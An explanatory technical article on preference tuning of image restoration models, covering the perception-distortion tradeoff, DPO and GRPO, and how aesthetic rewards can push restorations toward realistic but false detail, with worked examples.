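# Pleasing versus faithful outputs when image restoration models are tuned on preferences

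## How image restoration works and how preference tuning is added

Image restoration is the task of estimating an original image from a degraded one. It includes super-resolution (enlarging a small image and filling in detail), denoising, deblurring, and reconstructing medical scans from incomplete measurements. Neural networks now do most of this work. To train one, researchers usually take sharp photographs, degrade them on purpose, and teach the network to recover the originals from the degraded copies. Each original is called the ground truth, and the network's restoration can be checked against it. In real use, there is normally no ground truth to check against.

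Since 2025 many research groups have added a further stage, preference tuning, which trains a restoration model toward outputs that people, or scoring models trained on people's ratings, rank higher. This training is meant to increase a number called the preference reward. But viewers may well like a picture whose details are wrong, which is harmless in a holiday snapshot but not in a photograph of a number plate or a scan of a liver.

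### Why one input fits many originals

Bahat and Michaeli (2019), in *Explorable Super Resolution*, write the loss of resolution as

$$y = Hx$$

where $x$ is the original as a long list of pixel values, $y$ is the small image, and $H$ is a matrix that blurs $x$ and throws most of the pixels away. If the small image is four times smaller in each direction, $x$ has sixteen values for every one in $y$. That is sixteen unknowns per equation, so the equations cannot settle what $x$ was.

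Suppose a camera shrinks an image by averaging each block of four pixels into one, and one block comes out as 100. The original block may have held four pixels of 100, or two of 200 and two of 0, arranged as a vertical stripe, a horizontal stripe or a chequerboard. All of these average to 100. Mathematicians call a problem like this ill-posed because the data do not determine the answer.

The lost stripes are usually only texture, but sometimes they carry the meaning of the picture. Bahat and Michaeli took a low-resolution image of a car's number plate and tried to make the middle digit look like each digit from 0 to 9, while requiring every version to shrink back to exactly the original input. The digits 0, 1 and 8 all came out with only minor artefacts, so they were about equally credible on this test. The true digit was 1, but ESRGAN, a well-known super-resolution network, had returned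 something that a reader would probably take for a 0.

The input does rule out some possible originals. When the same two researchers tried to push a bone in a low-resolution shoulder X-ray into the position typical of a torn tendon, the image broke up into artefacts, which they took as a sign that a tear was unlikely. This is a visual test, not a calculated probability, so it deserves some caution. The probabilities of the possible originals, given the degraded image, are called the posterior. For the number plate, the posterior might be a third each for 0, 1 and 8. A restoration model has to turn these probabilities into one picture.

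### The blurred average and the sharp guess

The oldest method is to train the network to minimise its squared error. Suppose a pixel was either 0 or 200 in the original, with equal probability. A network that returns 100 is off by 100 in both cases, for a squared error of 10,000. A network that returns 200 is right half the time and off by 200 the other half, for an average squared error of 20,000. Training therefore favours 100, a grey that the pixel did not have in the original. In general, the output with the lowest expected squared error is the posterior mean of each pixel. For the number plate, this is a smear of a 0, a 1 and an 8 on top of one another.

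In *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network*, Ledig, Theis and colleagues (2016) blamed this averaging for the over-smooth results of existing super-resolution methods. They added a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to tell restored images from real photographs, while the first network is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Because a grey smear is easy to tell from a real photograph, this training pushes the restoring network toward a sharp image that could have been real.

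Much of the recent work builds on diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many small steps, guided by the degraded input. A number called the random seed determines the starting noise, so changing the seed produces a different picture from the same input. *Pixel Recursive Super Resolution* (2017) had already shown this variety with an earlier kind of generative model. When sampled repeatedly for one tiny input, the model produced a range of different images, none of them blurry.

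A model that makes sharp guesses will get some of them wrong. In the example above, the sharp answer doubles the expected squared error. Researchers call the average difference between restoration and ground truth *distortion*. *Realism*, or perceptual quality, is how closely the statistics of restored images match those of real ones. Researchers have proved that, beyond a certain point, a model can improve one only by making the other worse.

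### Scores with and without the original

The standard measure of distortion is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. It starts from the mean squared error (MSE) over all pixels and puts it on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

Here 255 is the largest pixel value in an ordinary 8-bit image. If four pixels have true values of 100, 120, 140 and 160, and a restoration gives 110, 120, 130 and 160, the squared errors are 100, 0, 100 and 0. Their mean is 50, so the PSNR is about 31.1 dB. Higher is better, and doubling the mean squared error lowers the PSNR by about 3 dB.

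PSNR is a poor guide to how an image looks. In *Image Quality Assessment*, Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) distorted a picture of a boat in five ways, each with a mean squared error of 210 (a PSNR of 24.9 dB). The version with a uniform shift in brightness looks nearly perfect, while another is plainly blurred. Their alternative, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two images patch by patch in brightness, contrast and the pattern that remains after removing both. It gives the brightness-shifted boat 0.99 out of 1 and the blurred boat 0.71.

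*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPIPS, which measures how differently a deep neural network responds to the two images, with weights fitted to human judgments of similarity. Lower scores are better.

PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS are full-reference scores, because each compares the output with the ground truth. A no-reference score uses only the output. *MUSIQ* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2021), from Google, introduced a network of the same name that processes an image at several sizes and predicts the average rating people would give it. *Exploring CLIP for Assessing the Look and Feel of Images* (Wang, Chan and Loy, 2022) introduced CLIP-IQA, which uses CLIP, a model trained on huge numbers of captioned images, to compute whether a picture is closer to the words "Good photo" or "Bad photo". The plain version uses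 no human ratings. CLIP-IQA+ adjusts the two phrases to fit human ratings, which raises the rank correlation with human opinion from about 0.70 to 0.90 on one standard collection of photographs.

These are good results for the task the scores were designed for, but that task does not include checking whether a digit is correct. A restored number plate may look excellent with either a crisp 0 or a crisp 1, and a no-reference score has no reference image to compare it with.

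### From ranked outputs to a tuned model

Preference tuning relies on a restoration model producing different outputs from different seeds. In the most common form, researchers run a trained model on a degraded image several times, each time with a different seed. They rank the outputs, pair good ones with bad ones, and update the model so that it becomes more likely to produce the better output in each pair and less likely to produce the worse one. *DP2O-SR* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) drew 32 outputs per input for the smaller of its two models and matched each of the top eight with each of the bottom eight, which gives 64 pairs per image.

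The mathematics comes from work on language models. Write $y$ for the degraded input, and $a$ and $b$ for two restorations of it. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, assumes that every restoration has a hidden reward $r$, and that the chance of $a$ winning depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

$$P(a \succ b \mid y) = \sigma\big(r(y,a) - r(y,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

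With no gap the odds are even. A gap of 1 gives $a$ a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

The older way to use this was to fit a separate reward model to people's choices and then to raise its reward by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut, usually known as DPO. The best possible outcome of the reinforcement learning stage has a known formula:

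$$\pi^*(a \mid y) = \frac{1}{Z(y)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid y)$ is the probability with which the frozen copy produces $a$, the constant $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty on drift is, and $Z(y)$ merely makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(y,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid y)} + \beta \log Z(y)$$

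In practice $Z(y)$ is too expensive to compute. But it is the same for both restorations of one input, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry gap, and what remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(w \mid y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w \mid y)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(l \mid y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l \mid y)}\right)\right]$$

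The winner is $w$, the loser is $l$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. When training starts, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser, the loss drops to 0.22 with $\beta = 1$. The updates give the most weight to pairs the current model still ranks wrongly.

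DPO needs one adjustment for diffusion models, because the probability they assign to a whole image is hard to calculate. The diffusion version instead measures how well the model removes noise from the winner and from the loser, each relative to the frozen copy. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) describes DPO as the foundation of modern preference methods.

This loss does not directly include the ground truth. The ground truth can influence it only through the ranking, if whoever builds the pairs uses a full-reference score to pick the preferred output.

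Reward feedback learning scores each output with a neural network instead of comparing pairs. Because the score comes from a network, training can calculate how a small change to each pixel would raise it and use this to adjust the restoration model's weights directly. This is quick, but it works only with scores that allow such a calculation, whereas DPO needs only to know which output in a pair was preferred.

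GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is reinforcement learning proper. At each update it draws a fresh group of outputs for the same input, scores them, and compares each reward $r_i$ with the group, in the form that Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, give:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Four outputs with scores of 60, 70, 70 and 80 get the values −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, and the update makes the output that scored 80 more likely and the one that scored 60 less likely. Unlike DPO, GRPO uses the size of the gaps between scores, not only their order. It also keeps sampling from the model as the model changes, while DPO usually learns from pairs collected beforehand. GRPO can use scores that reward feedback learning cannot, which is why *IRPO* (2025) chose it for a reward that included an expert-judgment score and an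 aesthetic score. The two methods can also be combined. *GDPO-SR* (2026) does this and forms its preferences during training.

### Whose preferences these are

In this literature, preferences usually come from automatic scores rather than from people comparing restored images. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization for Image Restoration*, report that no public dataset of human preferences for restoration existed and that collecting one is laborious. They picked winners and losers by the average of three no-reference scores, which they chose because those three agreed best with human judges in an experiment. Wu and colleagues ranked 1.92 million outputs with nine automatic scores and no human labels. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), on the related task of filling in missing parts of an image, took its preferences from ready-made reward models to save the cost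 of annotation.

Most of these scores are based on human ratings of other pictures. The collections used for MUSIQ include about 10,000 photographs from a public image database and 11,000 taken with 66 smartphones. People rated each photograph without seeing an original, so they could not mark a detail down for being false. For LPIPS, raters saw a small patch of the original and two damaged versions, and said which version was closer. Rewards built on MUSIQ and LPIPS are both "trained on human judgments", but only the LPIPS judgments measure closeness to an original.

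### False detail and its possible causes

Invented detail is meaningful content in a restored image that the original does not contain, such as a 0 where the number plate had a 1. The papers mostly call it hallucination, but they do not all define it the same way.

Reward hacking, which is distinct from invented detail, means raising the reward by exploiting its flaws while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse. Liu and colleagues consider reward models for images especially prone to it. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) lists repetitive structures and over-amplified local patterns among the symptoms in diffusion models, and *Follow-Your-Preference++* traces the problem to reward models' biases in brightness, composition and colour. Reward hacking and invented detail can each occur without the other. A brick wall that comes out garish and over-sharpened may be a case of reward hacking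 even if every brick is in the right place. A clean, attractive but wrong digit is invented detail, but it isn't reward hacking if the reward is meant to measure only how good the image looks.

When a tuned model produces a false digit, the preference reward is only one possible cause. The input may lack the information needed to identify the digit, and then any model that commits to one will often be wrong, however it was trained. Training for realism makes the model commit, whereas a network trained on squared error would have left a blur. The preference reward might add to the problem by favouring the sharpest-looking candidate or by encouraging texture where the original was smooth. It might instead reduce the problem if it includes a comparison with the ground truth.

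Preference rewards may push restoration models to invent detail that looks right but is false, but the models may already produce some of that detail before tuning. Separating these causes requires experiments that hold the input and the starting model fixed and change the reward. *FoA-SR* (2026) does this by ranking the same set of outputs once for faithfulness and once for appearance.

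## What mathematics proves about realism and accuracy

*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) proves that accuracy and realism conflict. In the proof, the original image $X$ is a random draw from all natural images, $Y$ is its degraded version, and $\hat X$ is the restoration. The model receives only $Y$, so $\hat X$ can depend on $Y$ and a random seed, but on nothing else about $X$.

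Distortion is the expected difference between original and restoration,

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)]$$

where $\Delta$ is any full-reference measure that equals zero when the two images are identical. Squared error qualifies, and so does SSIM once it is flipped so that lower is better. Realism is

$$d(p_X, p_{\hat X})$$

where $p_X$ is the distribution of natural images and $p_{\hat X}$ is the distribution of everything the model produces, over all its inputs. The function $d$ is a divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions match and positive when they don't, so lower means more realistic. This definition never pairs a restoration with its own original. As Blau and Michaeli point out, a model could ignore its input, return a random photograph of something else, and still be perfectly realistic.

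They also tie this rather abstract distance to an experiment. Show an observer one image, which is real or restored with equal probability, and ask which it is. The best possible observer succeeds with probability

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\text{TV}}(p_X, p_{\hat X})$$

Here $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one set of images. It runs from 0 to 1. Suppose 30% of a model's faces have waxy skin that real photographs never show, and the other 70% look exactly like real photographs. The distance is then 0.3, and the best possible observer is right 65% of the time, because they correctly identify every real photograph but only 30% of the restorations. At a distance of zero, the observer can only guess. Human observers are not ideal, so they may fail to notice a lack of realism.

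### Why the boundary exists for every distortion measure

For each level of distortion $D$, Blau and Michaeli ask how realistic any model could possibly be:

$$P(D) = \min_{\hat X \,:\, \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)] \le D} d(p_X, p_{\hat X})$$

The minimum covers every possible rule for turning a degraded image into a restoration, including rules nobody has thought of yet, so every model lies on or above this curve.

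The curve never rises as $D$ grows, because a looser limit on distortion allows every model that the tighter limit allowed, and the minimum over a larger set cannot be higher. This holds however $\Delta$ measures difference, so it covers PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and any other full-reference score.

For most common divergences, including total variation, the curve is also convex. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two models to run on each input. The distortion of this combination is the average of the two models' distortions, and its divergence from real images is at most the average of their divergences. The best model at that average distortion must have a divergence at least as low as the combination's. Because the curve is convex, the conflict is sharpest at the extremes. Making a very accurate model slightly more accurate requires giving up a lot of realism, and gaining the last bit of realism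 requires giving up a lot of accuracy.

A curve that never rises could still be flat at zero, which would mean that accuracy and realism don't conflict. So Blau and Michaeli also asked whether the outputs of the most accurate estimate follow the distribution of natural images. For a particular task and distortion measure, they might. But if the most accurate estimate is unique, an arbitrarily small change to the images or the degradation is enough to break the match. If several estimates tie for most accurate, at least one of them fails to match. Minimizing distortion therefore doesn't reliably produce realistic images, whichever measure is used.

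Minimizing squared error averages the possible originals into a blur. Picking the single most probable original avoids the blur but can still misrepresent how often each kind of original occurs. Suppose the original is a number that is −1 or +1 with probability 0.4 each and 0 with probability 0.2, and standard Gaussian noise is added to it. The most probable original is then −1 or +1 for every input. Each output is a valid value, but none is ever 0, although a fifth of the originals are. Blau and Michaeli found the same problem with a grid of handwritten digits in which about one tile in eleven was blank. As they added noise, this rule filled more and more of the grid with blanks.

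They then compared 16 super-resolution methods on a standard set of photographs, plotting a no-reference score against six full-reference ones. In all six plots, no method fell in the corner for high accuracy and high realism. Among the methods close to that corner, those with better realism had worse distortion. Further away, realism and accuracy could improve together. This matters for tuning because a mediocre model is not on the boundary, so the theorem does not rule out improving both.

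### The exact price in squared error

Blau and Michaeli's theorem gives the general shape of the curve but not its formula. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (Freirich, Michaeli and Meir, 2021) gives the formula for the case where accuracy is measured by squared error and realism by a divergence called the Wasserstein-2 distance. This distance is the square root of the smallest average squared difference that can be achieved by pairing restored images with real ones. A restored image need not be paired with its own original.

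They turn the question round and ask for the lowest distortion at a given distance $P$ from real images:

$$D(P) = D^* + \big(\max(P^* - P,\, 0)\big)^2$$

$D^*$ is the error of the posterior mean, and $P^*$ is the distance between its blurred outputs and real images. These two numbers determine the whole curve for any images and any degradation.

The derivation is short. Since a restoration can depend on the original only through the input, its squared error splits into two parts:

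$$\mathbb{E}\|X-\hat X\|^2 = D^* + \mathbb{E}\|\hat X - X^*\|^2$$

where $X^*$ is the posterior mean. No model can avoid the first part. The second is the price of moving away from the blurred average. To get within $P$ of real images, the outputs have to cover a distance of at least $P^* - P$, and the price is that distance squared.

Suppose each image is a single number $X$, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and its degraded version is $Y = X + N$, where $N$ is Gaussian noise, also of variance 1. Half the variation in $Y$ comes from the original and half from the noise, so the posterior mean is $0.5Y$, with an average squared error of 0.5. But $Y$ has variance 2, so $0.5Y$ has variance $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$, while real values have variance 1. The estimates bunch too closely around zero, which is the one-number equivalent of blur. An ideal observer shown a single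 value could tell whether it was real or restored about 58% of the time.

The obvious repair is to stretch the estimates until their variance is 1. That means multiplying them by $\sqrt{2}$, which gives $0.707Y$. For two Gaussians with the same mean, the Wasserstein-2 distance is simply the difference between their standard deviations, so $P^* = 1 - 0.707 = 0.293$. The formula then gives

$$D(0) = 0.5 + 0.293^2 = 0.586$$

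Full realism increases squared error by 17%, or about 0.7 dB. The error rises slowly at first. The estimate $0.604Y$ is halfway in realism between the most accurate estimate and the fully realistic one, and its error is 0.521, so the first half of the gain in realism adds only a quarter of the extra error.

Many other estimates are also fully realistic, but most have larger errors. A posterior sample, which draws one of the possible originals at random according to its probability, has an error of 1.0. A random draw that ignores $Y$ has an error of 2.0. Even $-0.707Y$, which gets the sign wrong more often than not and has an error of 3.4, has exactly the right distribution. Realism in this sense puts almost no limit on the error, which stays low only if the realistic estimate is also chosen to minimize it.

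### A ceiling of 3 dB

Blau and Michaeli proved that, in squared error, full realism never has to cost more than a doubling:

$$D_{\max} \le 2 D_{\min}$$

$D_{\min}$ is the lowest possible mean squared error, and $D_{\max}$ is the lowest that a fully realistic estimate can reach. $D_{\max}$ is at most $2D_{\min}$, because a sample from the posterior is fully realistic and has an error of $2D_{\min}$. Given the input, the original and the sample are independent draws from the same posterior. Each has an average squared distance of $D_{\min}$ from the posterior mean, so the average squared distance between them is $2D_{\min}$. Doubling the error lowers PSNR by about 3 dB.

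In the worked example, realism reduces accuracy by much less than 3 dB because the input carries some information about every part of the image. Freirich and colleagues show that the loss reaches the full 3 dB when the input determines some components of the image exactly and gives no information about the rest. They think this is rare in practice, so posterior sampling usually gives up more accuracy than realism requires. But it does happen when the degradation has completely erased a detail. For the pixel that was either 0 or 200, a sharp guess has double the squared error of the grey average, and no realistic answer has a lower error.

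In Blau and Michaeli's comparison, the super-resolution methods with the best realism were nearly 3 dB less accurate than the most accurate ones, which is close to the largest loss that realism should require. This limit also gives a rough test for later models. If a model falls more than 3 dB behind the most accurate one, realism doesn't explain the whole loss.

The 3 dB figure does not limit invented detail, because PSNR depends only on the average squared error across the image. A restoration of a one-megapixel photograph could be perfect except for 600 pixels, each wrong by 100 grey levels, which might be enough to turn a distant 1 into a 0. Its mean squared error would be 6 and its PSNR about 40 dB, the same as if every pixel were 2.4 levels too bright.

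### Moving along the curve without retraining

Freirich and colleagues also proved that the best estimate at any intermediate level of realism is a weighted average of two extremes, the posterior mean and the fully realistic estimate with the lowest error. In practice, one can blend the outputs of an accurate network and a realistic one pixel by pixel. They blended the outputs of EDSR, an accurate super-resolution network, and ESRGAN, the realistic one that got the number plate wrong. A blend with 12% EDSR had about the same error as an existing network trained for realism (18.15 grey levels against 18.09) and was measurably more realistic.

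Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026), in *Flow Map Denoisers*, get a similar range of outputs from one network. A flow map is a generative model trained to jump directly between any two points on the path from pure noise to a clean image. They turn this model into a denoiser with an adjustable setting, the lookahead. At the lowest lookahead the output is the posterior mean, and at the highest the outputs follow the distribution of clean images. For Gaussian data with equal variance in every direction, they prove that varying the lookahead traces the optimal curve exactly. In the worked example, the output runs from $0.5Y$ to $0.707Y$.

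For real photographs, they have experiments instead of a proof. They deleted 90% of the pixels from pictures of animal faces and restored them at both ends of the range. From the accurate end to the realistic end, PSNR fell from 25.0 to 23.2 dB, while FID, a distance between the statistics of restored and real images, improved from 13.5 to 9.1. The pattern held for most kinds of damage, but not near the realistic end when they cut out one large rectangle. Both this method and blending raise realism without a preference reward, so the two causes of false detail can be separated in practice.

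### Realism judged for each input

So far, realism has been a property of the full set of outputs. A much stricter but reasonable test would require the restorations of each input to vary as its possible originals do. This test changes how much accuracy a model must give up to be realistic.

In the worked example, the possible originals for the input $Y = 1$ have mean 0.5 and variance 0.5. The estimate $0.707Y$ returns 0.707 every time for this input. Over all inputs, its outputs are indistinguishable from real values, but for this one input they lack the variation of the possible originals. Only a posterior sample passes the stricter test of matching the possible originals for each input, and its error is 1.0.

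| Estimate | Average squared error | Realistic over all inputs | Realistic for each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean, $0.5Y$ | 0.5 | no | no |
| Stretched estimate, $0.707Y$ | 0.586 | yes | no |
| Posterior sample | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Random draw, ignoring $Y$ | 2.0 | yes | no |

Wang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Traversing Distortion-Perception Tradeoff using a Single Score-Based Generative Model*, derived the curve for the stricter test when the posterior is Gaussian. In the worked example it is

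$$D(P) = 0.5 + (0.707 - P)^2 \quad \text{for } P \le 0.707$$

This has the same form as Freirich and colleagues' formula, except that the distance to cover grows from 0.293 to 0.707. The distance is larger because a single fixed answer is further from the distribution of possible originals than the distribution of blurred averages is from that of real values. Full realism now lowers accuracy by exactly 3 dB for any Gaussian posterior, whereas over all inputs 3 dB was the maximum loss.

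Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, use the stricter test to connect realism with hallucination. They measure uncertainty by entropy power, which for a single Gaussian number is just its variance. For an image with $n$ pixel values, the inherent uncertainty of the task is

$$U = \frac{e^{2h/n}}{2\pi e}$$

where $h$ is the entropy of the original given the input, a measure of how widely the possible originals spread. It depends only on the images and the degradation. The uncertainty of a restoration is the entropy power of its error, $\hat X - X$, given the input.

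They prove that the error of a fully realistic restoration has at least twice the inherent uncertainty. The factor of two arises, like the 3 dB ceiling, because the restoration and the original are independent given the input. The entropy power of a sum or difference of independent quantities is at least the sum of their entropy powers. If the restoration and the original both have the posterior's entropy power, the error, which is their difference, has at least twice that. In the worked example, the inherent uncertainty is 0.5 and the posterior sample's is 1.0. As the realism requirement is relaxed, the required multiple falls gradually from two to one.

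Cohen and colleagues' result is a lower bound on error that holds for any distribution of images, while Blau and Michaeli's factor of two is an upper bound on the error one needs to accept for realism. The two results are consistent because they use different definitions of realism. The estimate $0.707Y$ has an error below Cohen and colleagues' bound only because it does not meet their definition.

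The link between uncertainty and hallucination is less rigorous than the theorem. Cohen and colleagues use the two words almost interchangeably, but entropy power measures the spread of all errors, so wrong blades of grass add to it just as a wrong digit does. They also could not calculate it for real images, because there is no reliable way to estimate entropy in so many dimensions. In their tests on super-resolution and on filling in missing regions, they instead used an upper bound based on how pixel errors vary together. By that measure, no model combined low uncertainty with high perceptual quality scores.

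A discriminator given only outputs can test realism over all inputs, and so can a person who rates pictures without seeing the degraded versions. Testing realism for each input would require many originals that all degrade to the same picture, and a photograph normally has only one. This stricter standard also makes deterministic models, which have no random seed, less stable. *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* (2023) proves, for every architecture and every degradation that loses information, that as such a model nears full realism judged jointly with the input, a tiny change in the input can cause a large change in the output. For example, to imitate the variety of possible number plates, the model would have to jump from a 0 to an 8 between two nearly identical inputs.

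*An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) reports that in image compression, the stricter test requires no more loss of accuracy than the weaker one if the encoder and decoder share no random numbers, with accuracy measured by squared error and realism by squared Wasserstein-2 distance. But a compression designer also chooses what information to discard, which someone restoring an old photograph cannot do.

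### When false detail is unavoidable

All of these results are averages, which are of limited use to a radiologist reading one scan. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) examines how large a false detail could be in the restoration of a particular input.

The feasible set contains every realistic image that could have produced the input, allowing for noise up to a fixed size. For the number plate, it would contain the versions with a 0, a 1 and an 8. The diameter of the set is the largest difference between any two of its images, measured inside a chosen region, such as the digit, because an average over the whole image would hide a small detail.

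Suppose a model returns only realistic images that match the input when degraded again, and its outputs for this input lie close together, as they do for any model that gives one answer. Then there is some possible original for which the model inserts a false detail, of any size up to half the diameter of the feasible set. This is because the model's answer is itself a member of that set, and some other member lies at least half the diameter away. If that other image was the true original, the answer is wrong. The same can be proved for realistic models whose output barely changes when noise disturbs the input, which is normally considered a virtue.

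The argument applies however the model was trained, including by preference tuning. Iagaru and colleagues also prove an upper limit: a realistic model that matches its inputs never inserts a detail larger than the largest diameter over all inputs.

The theorem does not apply if a model breaks one of its conditions, either by returning a blur instead of a realistic image or by returning several candidates instead of one. For the pixel that was 0 or 200, grey is wrong by at most 100, half the diameter, while a sharp guess can be wrong by 200. If the conditions hold, only a better measurement can reduce the worst-case error, by shrinking the feasible set.

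The theorem's weakness is that it doesn't account for probability. If a digit on a number plate has a 99% chance of being a 1 and a 1% chance of being a 7, a model that returns the 1 still counts as inserting false detail, because the 7 was possible. That standard seems too strict for holiday photographs, but perhaps about right for scans that might show a rare tumour.

Their experiment with handwritten digits supports the link between invented detail and missing information. They shrank the digits from 28 to 12 pixels across and trained the same network at three noise levels, leaving out all 1s, 3s and 4s each time. Without noise, the network restored the first 100 test images with no visible inventions, even for digits left out of training. With noise, it produced false digits, such as a 9 in place of a 4, with more of them at the higher noise level.

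Because the feasible set depends on the input and not on the true original, one can check for the risk of serious errors without ground truth. The first method searches a collection of images for those that would degrade to the given input, and picks the two that differ most. Any model's worst-case error is at least half their difference, and an expert can judge whether that difference matters. A finite collection can only underestimate the feasible set's diameter (the largest difference between any two of its images), but the estimate converges as the collection grows. The search worked for satellite pictures after Iagaru and colleagues cut them into more than 100,000 small patches. It failed for brain MRI because even the closest measurements among more than 16,500 slices differed by more than the noise.

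For MRI they used a second method, which tests one detail at a time and works whenever the degradation is a known linear operation. The user takes a detail from another image, removes the part that would show up in the measurements, and blends the rest into the restoration. If the result looks realistic, the measurements cannot show whether the detail is there. If the detail breaks up, the measurements do constrain it. This method resembles the shoulder X-ray test but has a clearer rule about what may change.

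Iagaru and colleagues removed the measurable part of a pineal cyst, a fluid-filled sac deep in the brain, and it still looked like a cyst. When they added it to a scan sampled at an eighth of the usual rate, the measurements hardly changed. A standard reconstruction network returned a brain without the cyst, so it would have missed this cyst in a patient who had it. A larger mass lost much of its appearance when they removed its measurable part. No reconstruction that agrees with the measurements could falsely contain that mass as it originally looked. The method is a tool for experts and can't detect errors automatically, because someone has to choose the detail and judge whether the result looks real.

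### What the theorems leave open

Most of these theorems describe the best that any model could do, or what every model of a certain kind must do. They do not show how close a particular network is to the best possible performance. Tuning a network that lies well above the curve may improve both its accuracy and its realism, or worsen both.

They also do not cover preference rewards. Realism compares two whole distributions, while a preference reward usually scores one picture at a time. If raters like blue skies, a model can raise its reward by making every sky blue, although real skies are often grey. Each picture might pass for a photograph, but the collection would be less realistic than before. So raising the reward need not move the model along the curve, and the 3 dB ceiling does not limit how much accuracy the model may lose. The effect depends on which of the possible originals the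 reward favours, and how strongly.

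## What a preference reward makes a restoration model do

If training works perfectly, the formula behind DPO predicts how a preference reward changes a model's outputs. Its proof is only a few lines long.

### From reward to probability

For a degraded input $y$, preference tuning with a penalty on drift looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\,[r(y,a)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

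The first term is the average reward of the model's restorations $a$. The second is the penalty, in which the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model has moved from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid y) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid y)}$$

It is zero if the two models give every restoration the same probability, and positive otherwise. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that the proof needs no other fact. In the DPO formula, $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$, so the reward equals $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(y)$. Substituting this into $J$ cancels the terms in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and leaves

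$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every model. The second is at most zero, and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best model is therefore $\pi^*$, which gives each output a probability proportional to its old probability times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$.

Physicists call this the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. Dymetman credits Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) with bringing it to control theory, and Ziebart (2010) with the reinforcement learning version. He thinks language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (2024) proposed the penalty for diffusion models because tuning on aesthetic scores alone produced high scores but little variety. The examples below apply the formula to restoration models, which is an inference from the mathematics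 and not an experimental result.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use the formula to compare two restorations of the same input:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid y)}{\pi^*(b \mid y)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid y)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y,a) - r(y,b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Tuning multiplies the starting model's odds between two outputs by a factor that depends only on their reward gap and $\beta$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence. This is a concern for restoration because a reward for attractive texture changes the probabilities just as a measurement of texture would, even though nobody has measured the texture.

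### A reward that favours brick

Suppose a photograph contains a wall so blurred that the input gives no information about whether it is smooth or brick. Of such walls, 80% are smooth and 20% are brick, and the starting model has learned these frequencies exactly. A no-reference reward scores brick 1 and smooth 0, perhaps because brick looks sharper, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

The smooth wall's weight stays at 0.8. The brick wall's weight rises from 0.2 to $0.2 \times e^{2} = 1.48$. Dividing each weight by the total of 2.28 gives 35% smooth and 65% brick.

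The penalty stops the model from always showing brick. Doing so would earn the full reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 0.80, leaving 0.20, the same as with no tuning. Showing brick 65% of the time earns a reward of 0.65 and incurs a penalty of 0.24, leaving 0.41, the highest value any model can reach.

Before tuning, the restoration matched the original with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. After tuning, this fell to $0.8 \times 0.35 + 0.2 \times 0.65 = 0.41$, and more than half of all restorations showed brick on a wall that had been smooth.

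Realism gets worse too. The model's restorations show brick 65% of the time, but real images show it only 20% of the time, so the total variation distance between the two has risen from 0 to 0.45. An ideal observer could tell real images from restored ones 72% of the time, up from 50%.

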